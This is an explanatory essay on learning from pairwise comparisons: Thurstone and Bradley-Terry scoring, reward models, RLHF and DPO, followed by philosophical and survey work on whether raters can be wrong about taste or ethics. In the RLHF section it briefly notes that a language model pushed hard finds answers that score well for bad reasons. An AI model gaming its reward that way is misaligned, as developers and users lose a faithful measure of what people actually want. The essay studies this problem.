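# Learning aesthetic taste and learning values from pairwise comparisons

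## How a model learns from choices between two options

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person, called the rater, chose. Developers of AI systems collect many of these comparisons and fit models to them, mostly because judging is easier than writing. People who could not write a good answer, or define one, can often say which of two answers is better.

The user of a writing assistant sees two versions of a paragraph and picks the plainer one. A rater reads short profiles of two patients and picks the one who should get the only available kidney, a choice that Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) put to 289 people in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A dataset stores each choice as a single row with the question, the two options and a mark for the winner ("A over B"). Both kinds of row have the same form, and the same formula can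 turn either into scores.

### From choices to scores

The formula has its roots in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Psychologists already had methods for measuring how well people tell weights or shades of grey apart, where an instrument can check the answer. Thurstone wanted to measure things for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. He started from the fact that the same person, shown the same two samples on another day, may choose differently. To account for this, he supposed that each sample has a typical perceived excellence, and that what the observer perceives on a particular day varies around that value in a bell curve. The closer two samples' typical values are, the more often the observer reverses the choice, so the frequency of reversals can be used to calculate the distance between them.

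Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, then applied the idea to a moral question. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and told them to underline the more serious offence in each. If 90% of people call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must be further apart in seriousness than B and C. Thurstone used many such proportions to build a single scale, which fitted the students' choices well. It predicted that 83% of them would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. Although a majority of 56% had called homicide worse than rape, rape ranked as the most serious offence on the scale, because Thurstone scored each offence against all the others.

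Thurstone admitted a gap in his reasoning. He had designed the method for one observer who answers the same question hundreds of times, but he had 266 observers who each answered once. To use the method, he had to treat disagreement between people as if it were inconsistency in one person's answers.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version now in common use in 1952. They had rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo worked out for chess in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a score *s* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

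$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

If the plain paragraph has a score of 1.0 and the ornate one 0.2, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that the user picks the plain paragraph is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Thurstone's model uses a bell curve instead of the logistic curve, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data.

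The formula assumes that odds multiply. A 69% chance corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. If A beats B at those odds and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at about 5 to 1, or 83% of the time. This assumption lets the model predict choices for pairs that no rater has seen. It may be false for people, since a person can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and scores on a single line can't represent that pattern.

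To find the scores, a statistician works backwards by maximum likelihood: of all possible scores, take those under which the recorded choices were most probable. With only two options the answer can be written down directly. If the user picked the plain paragraph 69 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 69/31, which is 0.8. With many options a computer adjusts the scores step by step to make a total penalty as small as possible. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of

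$$-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 for choosing the plain paragraph and 1.17 for choosing the ornate one, so surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones. If an option wins every time, the penalty keeps shrinking as its score rises, so no finite score is best.

### From scores to a trained language model

Thurstone had only 19 offences to score, so a table of 19 scores was enough. A table won't work for a language model, because it can write an unlimited number of paragraphs and almost every pair a rater sees will be new. Developers need a rule that takes any text and returns a score. A model trained on comparisons to do this is called a reward model.

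Developers usually build the scoring model from an existing language model, as Lambert (2025) details in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The language model represents a prompt and answer internally as a long list of numbers, and the developer adds a small layer that converts this list into a single score for the answer. Training uses the same penalty as before. For each recorded pair, the model scores both answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because repetition can lead the model to memorize the pairs.

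The reward model generalizes because it scores every paragraph with the same weights. If a user keeps choosing paragraphs with short sentences and common words, the weights that respond to those features come to raise the score, even for paragraphs the user has never read. The same happens with anything else the chosen paragraphs have in common. Plain paragraphs also tend to be short, so a reward model fitted to a few dozen choices may have learned to reward brevity. Pooling choices from different people causes another problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model shared by both users ends up scoring the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Personalized reward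 models avoid this by letting the score depend on the user.

A score does nothing to a chatbot until someone trains the chatbot on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect comparisons between its answers, and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what raters want, and a language model pushed hard enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the best possible trained model, π\*, then has a simple form:

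$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, *r* its score and π_ref the starting model. A small β can turn a user's mild, inconsistent preference into a nearly fixed choice by the model. Suppose the starting model can write only the two paragraphs from before and writes them equally often. With β at 1, the trained model writes the plain one 69% of the time, as often as the user picked it. With β at 0.1, it writes the plain one more than 99.9% of the time.

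Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Its inventors noticed that the equation above can be turned around. If every reward function implies a best language model, then every language model implies a reward function, and the score of an answer is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is than the starting model to write it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put two such scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and the extra term cancels. What remains is a penalty that a developer can compute from the pairs and the two language models alone:

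$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for chosen and rejected, and σ is the same logistic curve as before. Training lowers the penalty by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. It still fits a Bradley–Terry score to the rater's choices, so any doubt about what that score means also applies to DPO.

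Both methods are now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly train the model on the result of that check. They still use comparisons for what no program can check, and Lambert describes the comparison stage as mostly about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

### What a comparison leaves out

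The dataset records which option a user chose but not why. The user may have picked the plainer of two paragraphs because it read faster or because the ornate one contained a mistake, and the row in the dataset would be the same. Thurstone held that any such measurement must begin by specifying what people are to judge, such as weight, greyness or excellence. A chatbot that asks a user which of two answers is better specifies very little. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be incorrect.

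Choices between two options also leave out how strongly a rater prefers one to the other, even when that information was collected. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, raters marked their preference on an eight-step scale from strongly A to strongly B, but the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill (2025) proves that no algorithm working from such choices alone can systematically find the model people most prefer. For example, if one candidate model fixes a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt, each improvement counts as one win, and there is no way to tell from the wins which matters more. Whitfill also collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and models trained with them did better on standard tests than models trained only on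 choices.

The difference between two fitted scores reflects how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. A user who mildly prefers plain prose but picks it every time produces a very large difference. If a rater agonizes over a choice between two patients and would split evenly if asked a hundred times, the difference is zero, even though a life depends on the answer.

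Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but Whitfill's problem arises when a gain in one place has to be weighed against a loss in another.

Finally, comparisons do not set a zero point. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves the probability unchanged. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 give the same 69% as 1.0 and 0.2. Thurstone chose to put his zero at vagrancy, the offence his students thought least serious. For text, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *PerSPL* with two prompts, one whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the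 right order, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the chosen answer to the second, and nothing in the comparisons shows that this is wrong.

Because the scores have no fixed zero, comparisons alone can show that one answer beat another, but not whether either is acceptable. It also means that scores can't meaningfully be added. If one patient has a score of 3 and two others have 1 each, the single patient seems to outweigh the pair, 3 to 2. But the scores would fit the data equally well if each were 5 higher, and then the pair would outweigh the single patient, 12 to 8.

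### Checking the model against the rater

Researchers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set some of a rater's comparisons aside before training, then count how often the trained model gives the higher score to the option the rater chose. Random guessing would be right half the time. Xu and colleagues tested personalized models on users whose other choices were in the training data. The best personalized model predicted about 71% of users' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and 83% of their choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous chatbots.

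The measure counts narrow and wide wins alike. It also cannot detect the missing zero, as Xu and colleagues note, since their model with scores of 101, 100, 1 and 0 gets 100%. When raters are inconsistent, the highest achievable score is below 100%. If a user would pick the plain paragraph 69% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 69% of those picks.

A deeper limit of held-out accuracy is that it treats the rater's own choices as the truth. If a rater always prefers the more confident of two answers, right or wrong, a model that does the same will score 100%. This seems harmless for the user who likes plain paragraphs, because it is hard to see what other standard the model should meet. In the kidney case, a model could score highly by picking the same patients as the raters even if those patients should not have had the kidneys, and more held-out comparisons from the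 same raters would not reveal the error.

Thurstone said that he was measuring the seriousness of crimes "as judged", and allowed that the judgments might be "quite wrong" by some objective standard. That was reasonable for a psychologist who wanted to describe what his students thought. A developer who trains a machine to act on the scores needs to know the target, which is what the machine is supposed to match. The target could be what the rater likes now, what the rater would say after thinking it over, or something that holds regardless of what the rater thinks. The same data and formula are compatible with all three, so they don't show which one the fitted score measures.

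## Whether a person can be wrong about their own taste

The user who picks the plain paragraph seems to have rater authority, which the rater in the kidney case lacks. A rater has this authority when their sincere preference determines the correct answer for the purpose at hand.

"Settles" means more than "is good evidence for". A surgeon may nearly always be right about which patients will survive an operation, but has no authority in this sense, because whether the patients survive is what settles the matter. "Sincere" rules out slips of the finger and choices made to impress a researcher. "For the purpose at hand" means that authority depends on the task, so a user may have authority over which paragraph goes into their diary, but not over which has fewer spelling mistakes.

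Whether a user has this authority depends on what they mean by their choice. Someone who picks the plain paragraph may mean "I like this", "I would like this if I knew it better" or "this is good", and these claims can be wrong in different ways.

### Liking something now and liking it later

People are least likely to be wrong about their taste when they simply say "I like this", since people who are bored usually know it. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, the painter and essayist Kevin Melchionne argues that most of what people call their taste goes well beyond such simple reports. Someone who says they like Cézanne because of his colours is making a claim about what caused a feeling, and they may have inferred that cause from reading that Cézanne is famous for colour. People can also misjudge past experiences. In studies that Melchionne cites, people judged a past annoying noise or painful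 episode mainly by its most extreme moment and its end.

So a user can be wrong about why they liked a paragraph, and about how much they enjoyed a long story. It is harder to see how they could be wrong about which of two short paragraphs on the screen pleases them more right now. Melchionne thinks even this can happen, because people suppress or exaggerate their responses to fit the taste they want to have. A user who wants to be someone who reads difficult poetry may pick the difficult poem without enjoying it. In that case, what the user likes is still authoritative, but their choice is an inaccurate record of it.

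"I would like this if I knew it better" is a prediction, and it can be wrong because people don't always like a thing more when they know it better. David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that florid writing often pleases at first and then palls. A contributor to the blog Aesthetics for Birds recalls works that gave enormous pleasure in the writer's teens but give much less now that the writer knows more about art.

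### Hume's case for a standard

"This is good" is a claim that other people can dispute. Hume begins with the best argument that such disputes are pointless. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the mind, so only one of a thousand conflicting opinions can be true. But a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so if a thousand people feel differently about a poem, none of them is mistaken. This is the reasoning behind the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes.

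Hume then points out that people drop the proverb when the gap between two works is wide. He says that anyone who called John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, the equal of John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who said that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. According to *Ogilby, Milton, Canary Wine, and the Red Scorpion* (2013), we usually ask such a person to take another look at *Paradise Lost*, and if they persist, we suspect that they are joking or fooling themselves.

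This shows that people rank tastes, but not that they are right to do so. To explain how one person's taste could be better than another's, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza try the wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

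The key proves that the kinsmen had noticed something real, but not that leather makes wine worse. A drinker who noticed the leather and enjoyed it would have made no mistake that the key could reveal. Hume's argument about writing has the same limit. He says we can correct a bad critic by showing them a principle of good writing, illustrating it with examples where their own taste agrees, and then showing that it applies to the passage they misjudged. The critic will have to admit to having missed something. This works on a user who hates repetition everywhere else but has picked a paragraph without noticing that it repeats itself, because that user is wrong by their own standards. The argument can't show that a user who sees the repetition and likes it is mistaken.

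Hume argues that some people are better judges of art than others. A true judge has good sense, a delicate taste that picks up small details, practice in the art, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste. It may be hard to say who they are, but Hume considers that a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

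Trained judges may agree only because they had the same training. Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* compares them to priests who share an elaborate system of purity rules. The priests apply the rules consistently and feel real disgust when someone breaks them, but an outsider has no reason to care. The post adds that sophisticated opinion favoured Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and laughed at it by 1950, which is too fast for a change in human nature. Hume's answer to fashion was to trust lasting admiration, such as that for Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. But nobody can apply that test to a newly written email.

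Hume also allowed for differences that no judge can resolve. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person likes concise writing and another likes it rich and ornamented, an example close to the choice between the plain and the ornate paragraph. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard exists for deciding between them.

The modern term is faultless disagreement, which means a disagreement in which neither side is mistaken. If one user says "I like plain prose" and another says "I like ornate prose", neither is mistaken, but they don't disagree, since each is describing only themselves. If they say "plain prose is better" and "ornate prose is better", they do disagree, but it is harder to explain how neither is mistaken. Hume's explanation covers only differences that come from temperament, age or the customs of a country.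 When the difference comes from inattention or prejudice, he thinks one side is at fault.

### Kant's distinction between the agreeable and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant drew the distinction differently, according to what a speaker is claiming. The "Analytic of the Beautiful" (1790) defines the agreeable as whatever pleases the senses immediately. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will not mind if someone corrects him to "agreeable to me". People also differ over the colour violet or the sound of wind instruments, and Kant thought it folly to call anyone's reaction incorrect.

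Someone who calls a poem beautiful claims more than this, because they expect everyone else to agree and find fault with those who don't. Kant traced the pleasure to the free play of mental faculties that all people share, rather than to anyone's private interests. He concluded that everyone ought to be able to feel it, even though he did not think beauty was a property of the object.

In Kant's terms, a rater has authority over what is agreeable but not over what is beautiful. When chatbot users are asked "which do you prefer?", the question is about the agreeable, while "which is better written?" may be about something closer to beauty.

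### What people say when they disagree about beauty

Hume and Kant both assumed that ordinary people treat at least some judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, such as a landscape or a work of art. They then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all, and chose one of three descriptions: one of the two is correct and the other is not, both are correct, or neither is correct because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in this case.

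Only 7% said that one side must be wrong. The other 93% treated the disagreement as faultless, with 41% saying that both sides were correct and 52% that neither was. Those who thought one side was wrong were also less sure of their answer.

In the European countries, 4.8% said that one side was wrong, compared with 22.0% in the samples from India and Indonesia, which consisted of 200 students. That answer was still the least popular in every region. Regions differed more on the other two options. In East Asia, 54.0% said that both sides were correct, while in South America, 68.8% said that talk of correctness made no sense.

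The wording may have pushed people towards these answers. If one person *finds* a thing beautiful and another doesn't, each is reporting their own reaction, so both can be correct. To check, Cova and colleagues gave some Americans a similar dispute about whether a distant tower was round, and 70.2% said that one side was wrong, compared with 13% for a dispute about a painting. When the speaker said that the painting "is beautiful", the figure rose to 23.3%. The wording does matter, but most people still did not think that either side was wrong.

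Contesi, Terrone and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*. Philosophers always knew that people *say* taste is subjective, since there is a proverb to that effect. The puzzle is that the same people argue about films, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as ridiculous. A survey of stated beliefs can't show that people don't behave this way, just as an employer's sincere claim not to be racist can't show that they treat all job applications alike.

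Contesi and colleagues are right that the survey did not test behaviour, but the behaviour is also hard to interpret. Cova and colleagues suggest that people who argue about a painting may be trying to change each other's feelings, without thinking that either of them has the facts wrong. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz asked 241 Americans whether they had ever thought one person had better taste than another, and 93% had. Nearly as many thought people could improve their taste. Participants also applied the distinction to food and wine, where Kant thought everyone had their own taste. But when asked what "good taste" meant, about a quarter described an ability to tell good art from bad, and another quarter said it meant liking the same things they did. Only 1.3% mentioned agreement with experts, the answer closest to Hume's view.

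None of this can settle whether people *can* be wrong about beauty, since most people might be mistaken about that question. But it makes it risky to assume that a rater who marks one poem as better is claiming more than a preference.

### Taking someone else's word for it

It often seems odd to take someone else's word that something is beautiful, even though a sensible person should be able to learn from better judges of beauty, if they exist, just as they learn facts from an atlas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) gives the case of Evelyn, who hears from the editor of a film magazine that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made. It would be strange for her to form a confident opinion that the film is excellent on that basis alone. She can say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without having been there, but if she says that *Guernica*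 is harrowing, admitting that she has never seen it undermines her claim.

Pessimists about aesthetic testimony think people should not base judgments of beauty on another person's word. Some think testimony cannot provide knowledge of beauty, because knowing that a painting is beautiful requires grasping how its beauty arises from its particular colours and shapes. Others accept that it can, but still object to relying on it. The philosopher Thi Nguyen compares relying on testimony to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, when the point is to run it.

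Optimists think that testimony about beauty can be good evidence. They explain the oddness by ordinary facts, such as that many people who talk about art are snobs or know little about it. *My Delicate Taste*, a defence of optimism, notes that one can reasonably believe that there are great poems in Chinese without having read any. Its main example comes from a novel by Rebecca West, in which a mediocre music teacher, Miss Beevor, is convinced that her pupil Cordelia is a gifted violinist. A famous teacher hears Cordelia play and tells them that she is not. Miss Beevor has good reason to believe him, even though Cordelia still sounds gifted to her.

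The optimists seem to have the stronger position here, because Cordelia is about to stake her career on the answer, while the pessimists' cases mostly concern people who only have to decide what to think of a film. But even if the pessimists are right and Miss Beevor has to judge Cordelia's playing for herself, she can still judge it badly, so raters' judgments would not settle what is beautiful.

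Both camps, even the optimists, accept that a critic's word cannot give anyone the experience of appreciating a work. The famous teacher can show Miss Beevor that she was wrong about Cordelia's talent, but not that she failed to enjoy the music.

### What a user has the last word on

A user is still authoritative about what pleases them in output made for them. If someone asks a chatbot for a bedtime story in a style they enjoy, the purpose is their enjoyment, so whether they enjoy the style determines whether it was right. A critic who calls the story sentimental rubbish can also be correct. The user's authority doesn't extend to whether the story is beautiful, why they liked it, or whether they will like it next year.

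Acquired tastes complicate the claim that users are the authority on their own taste. A user might dislike terse prose now but come to love it after reading it for a month. They are still the authority on their present dislike, but a well-informed program might predict their future taste better than they can. That prediction does not by itself justify writing tersely for them. Arielli (2016), in *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, observes that people find even deliberately changing one's own tastes suspect, because preferences seem to be part of who one is. It would be stranger still for a program to change someone's tastes unasked. Users can, however, ask for help developing their taste. When Bonard and colleagues asked how people could improve their taste, 40% of those who thought it possible recommended exposure to a wide variety of works, and 11% recommended trying unfamiliar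 or disliked things. If a user wants that kind of help, the program's purpose changes, and whether they immediately like what it writes no longer settles whether it did well.

Regretted choices are a harder case, because the user only asked for what they liked. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All 43 then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, chose one to take home. Of the students who had not written reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had.

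About three and a half weeks later, the researchers telephoned to ask whether the students still had their posters, had hung them up and still liked them. Those who had written reasons were less satisfied on average, although they had rated their posters about as highly as the others had when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues think that writing reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, and that people's usual way of responding returns later. The experiment was small. Satisfaction was also lower among reason-givers who took a Monet or a Van Gogh, so switching to a cat poster doesn't fully explain the difference.

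The students' choices seem to have accurately reflected what they liked that day but poorly predicted what they would like a month later. Wilson's group had earlier compared people's choices of jam with expert ratings, but Wilson and colleagues themselves asked what harm there was in preferring a different brand from the experts. The poster study instead judged the students' choices by their own later feelings. The limited claim therefore holds only if it specifies a time. A developer has to decide whether a writing assistant should match what the user likes when choosing or what they will still be glad of later, and the user's clicks record only the first.

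The words "made for them" matter most when someone chooses on another person's behalf. A novice buying wine for an expert may know that they themselves love the sweet bottle and still buy the wrong one. The present is a good choice if the expert enjoys it, and the novice can only guess at that. About 7% of the people Bonard and colleagues questioned defined good taste as the ability to guess what will please others. Much of what people ask a writing assistant to write is also meant for someone else, such as a cover letter for an employer or a wedding speech for the guests. When a user picks between two drafts of a cover letter, they may be choosing the one they enjoy or the one they think the employer will like. In the second case they can be wrong, even though the choice looks like a matter of style.

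## What it means for a rater to be wrong about ethics

Nobody can easily tell a user that they picked the wrong paragraph for their own diary. A rater who gives the only kidney to one patient instead of another is in a weaker position, for a reason that fits into three lines:

1. A moral judgment can be mistaken.
2. A comparison records which option the rater judged better, but not whether the judgment was correct.
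3. So a model that matches the comparisons perfectly can still be wrong.

Few people would dispute that a comparison records only the rater's choice, since the row in the dataset is the same whether the rater chose well or badly. The conclusion follows if the developer wants the model to be right, not merely to agree with the raters, and if moral judgments can be mistaken. The equivalent of that last condition fails in the diary case, where an answer is correct because the user likes it.

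### Theories on which moral judgments can be mistaken

Moral realists, also called objectivists, hold that actions are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, compare this with the shape of a computer screen, which would still be rectangular if everyone believed it was round. If realism is true, a rater in the kidney study can choose the wrong patient even if all 289 people make the same choice.

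Other philosophers don't rely on such independent facts but still distinguish a person's first reaction from what they would think under better conditions. According to ideal observer theories, for example, the right action is the one a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, 2020). On these views, a rater is wrong when their choice differs from the one they would have made with more knowledge and thought, which no dataset contains.

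Under relativism, whether a rater can be wrong depends on whose opinion determines what is right. Cultural relativists hold that an action is right if most people in a culture consider it right, so a rater who disagrees with most of their own culture is mistaken. A large, representative group of raters from one culture therefore could not be wrong as a group, even though a model fitted to a single dissenter among them would be wrong.

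A rater can be wrong about ethics unless what is right for each person is whatever that person believes, in which case error is almost impossible. Moral choices would then be like choices between paragraphs, and personalizing a model's ethics would make as much sense as personalizing its style. Error theorists, who think all moral claims are false, would agree that raters are mistaken, but they would say the same of every alternative, so their view gives a developer nothing to aim for.

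### Mistakes that don't require moral realism

A developer can find many mistakes without choosing among these theories, including some that come from false beliefs about facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. Suppose a charity asks a chatbot whether to spend its money on vaccines or on schools, and a rater prefers the answer that recommends vaccines because they think most children have had none. The rater's values may be fine, but the choice rests on a false belief. One remedy is to ask raters what they would prefer if the belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan call this a real but partial improvement, because a rater's existing beliefs can distort that answer too.

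Raters can also contradict themselves. A rater might give a kidney to Ann over Ben because she is younger, to Ben over Carl because he is sicker, and to Carl over Ann because he has waited longer. Each choice sounds reasonable, but if all three patients need the same kidney, the rater would object to giving it to any of them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system that copied such a pattern would imitate the person's lack of oversight without serving their interests. It describes a procedure that prevents circular choices. Once the rater has chosen Ann over Ben and Ben over Carl, the program records Ann over Carl without asking. The recorded choices are then consistent but not necessarily correct, because starting with a different two pairs would have put someone else first.

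An awkward pattern in a rater's choices isn't always a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes have no preference between two options because the options are good in such different ways. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A form with only two buttons records a preference even when the rater has none.

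Wording can change a moral choice when it shouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such framing effects among the systematic ways human decisions fall short. For example, a rater might approve of a treatment plan when the answer says it will save 200 of 600 patients, but reject the same plan when the answer says 400 will die. The rater would presumably agree that the two descriptions should not lead to different choices. This kind of mistake hardly arises when a user compares styles, because the wording is what the user is judging.

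Other choices go wrong even when the rater is well informed and consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and they may well be right about what they would enjoy, but the loss falls on the stories' writers, whom nobody asked. Teaching the users about publishing might change a few answers, but even a user who knew exactly what each writer would lose would have no right to give the writers' work away. The user lacks standing, which is the right to settle a question. The writers have a claim to be consulted even if they know less about the market than the users do. This argument relies on the moral principle that people shouldn't decide alone when others will bear the loss, but a relativist can accept that principle as easily as a realist.

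Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto in this case. For judgments about harmful text, they suggest choosing the raters whom the text would affect most. They argue that these people's interests deserve priority and that they usually know more about the harm. These two reasons may not apply to the same people. An outside expert might understand a harm better than the people who suffer it, and still not be entitled to accept it on their behalf.

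### Whether people think they can be wrong about ethics

*The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008) studied whether people treat their own moral judgments as fact or opinion. In the first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how far they agreed with 26 statements and marked each as true, false or an opinion. The statements concerned facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), social convention (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) and taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton).

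The researchers then picked five statements the student felt strongly about and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken, or could choose "other".

Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true and the person who disagreed mistaken, 1 for calling it an opinion on which neither need be mistaken, and 2 for a mixture. A second experiment, with 76 participants, replaced the question about truth with one about whether there could be a correct answer. The average scores were similar:

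| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Participants treated ethics much more like fact than like taste. Half of the responses about ethics received the full 3 points in the first experiment, and 70% did in the second. Only 7% of the people Cova and colleagues asked about beauty said that one side of a disagreement must be wrong, although the two studies worded their questions differently.

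These averages combine very different results for different issues. In the first experiment, 61% of students called the statement about bank robbery true, but only 36% called the statement that donating anonymously is good true, although nearly everyone agreed with both. Students leaned towards accepting abortion and assisted death in the cases described, yet only 2% and 8% called those statements true. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about the robbery, and 17% thought so about assisted death. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment gave the same status to all the ethical statements they rated. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, notes that people tend to treat an issue as subjective when it is politically controversial. So a rater may think they are reporting a fact when they compare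 two answers about robbery, but only giving an opinion when the answers are about abortion.

Later critics doubted that these questions measure belief in moral realism. Pölzler and Wright point out that a cultural relativist would also call the other person mistaken, because both people belonged to the same culture and a culture can have only one dominant view. A student who answered "false" to the statement that stem cell research is permissible may have meant only that they opposed the research. Hopster adds that surveys capture first reactions, which may differ from what people would say after reflection, and that a few statements can't represent ethics as a whole.

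These criticisms weaken the claim that the students were realists more than the narrower claim that they thought people could be mistaken about ethics. The argument about raters depends only on the narrower claim. A cultural relativist who calls a dissenter mistaken also thinks people can be mistaken about ethics.

Later studies support the variation between issues more than the high average. When other researchers let participants decide which statements were moral, the objectivity ratings for moral statements ranged from 5% to 85%. In a later study, Pölzler and Wright offered participants a wider choice of theories, and at least 87% of responses were non-objectivist. They concede that the design may have inflated this figure, because it offered more non-objectivist answers than objectivist ones.

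### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a rater's choice as evidence of the rater's values and reasons. They criticize what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI system should therefore satisfy those preferences. On their account, people construct preferences. A person assesses each option by separate values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then chooses.

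Suppose a friend has asked for an opinion on their novel, and a rater is comparing a blunt reply with a gentle one. The rater weighs honesty against kindness, decides that kindness matters more here, and picks the gentle reply. The dataset records only that choice. A model trained on many such choices may learn to prefer gentle answers, and then give a vague answer to a patient who asks about a tumour, where the same rater would have put honesty first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a model has to represent the reasons behind people's preferences to extend them to new cases in ways those people would endorse.

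Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers misdescribe what raters do in RLHF. Developers usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater would enjoy. The rater is therefore judging how well an answer meets a standard, and the developer uses many such judgments to teach the model an approximation of that standard. They conclude that the standard is the proper target. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, and they argue that the people with a stake in that ideal should negotiate its content. The assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but as part of helping that user well.

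Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another and a single score can represent the result. Choosing a style for one's own diary seems to be such a task.

A defender of preferences could aim instead for informed preferences, meaning what raters would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But a person's values can also change by drift or by deliberate choice, and then the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that any such correction brings in an outside judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as full information and the preferences don't determine that.

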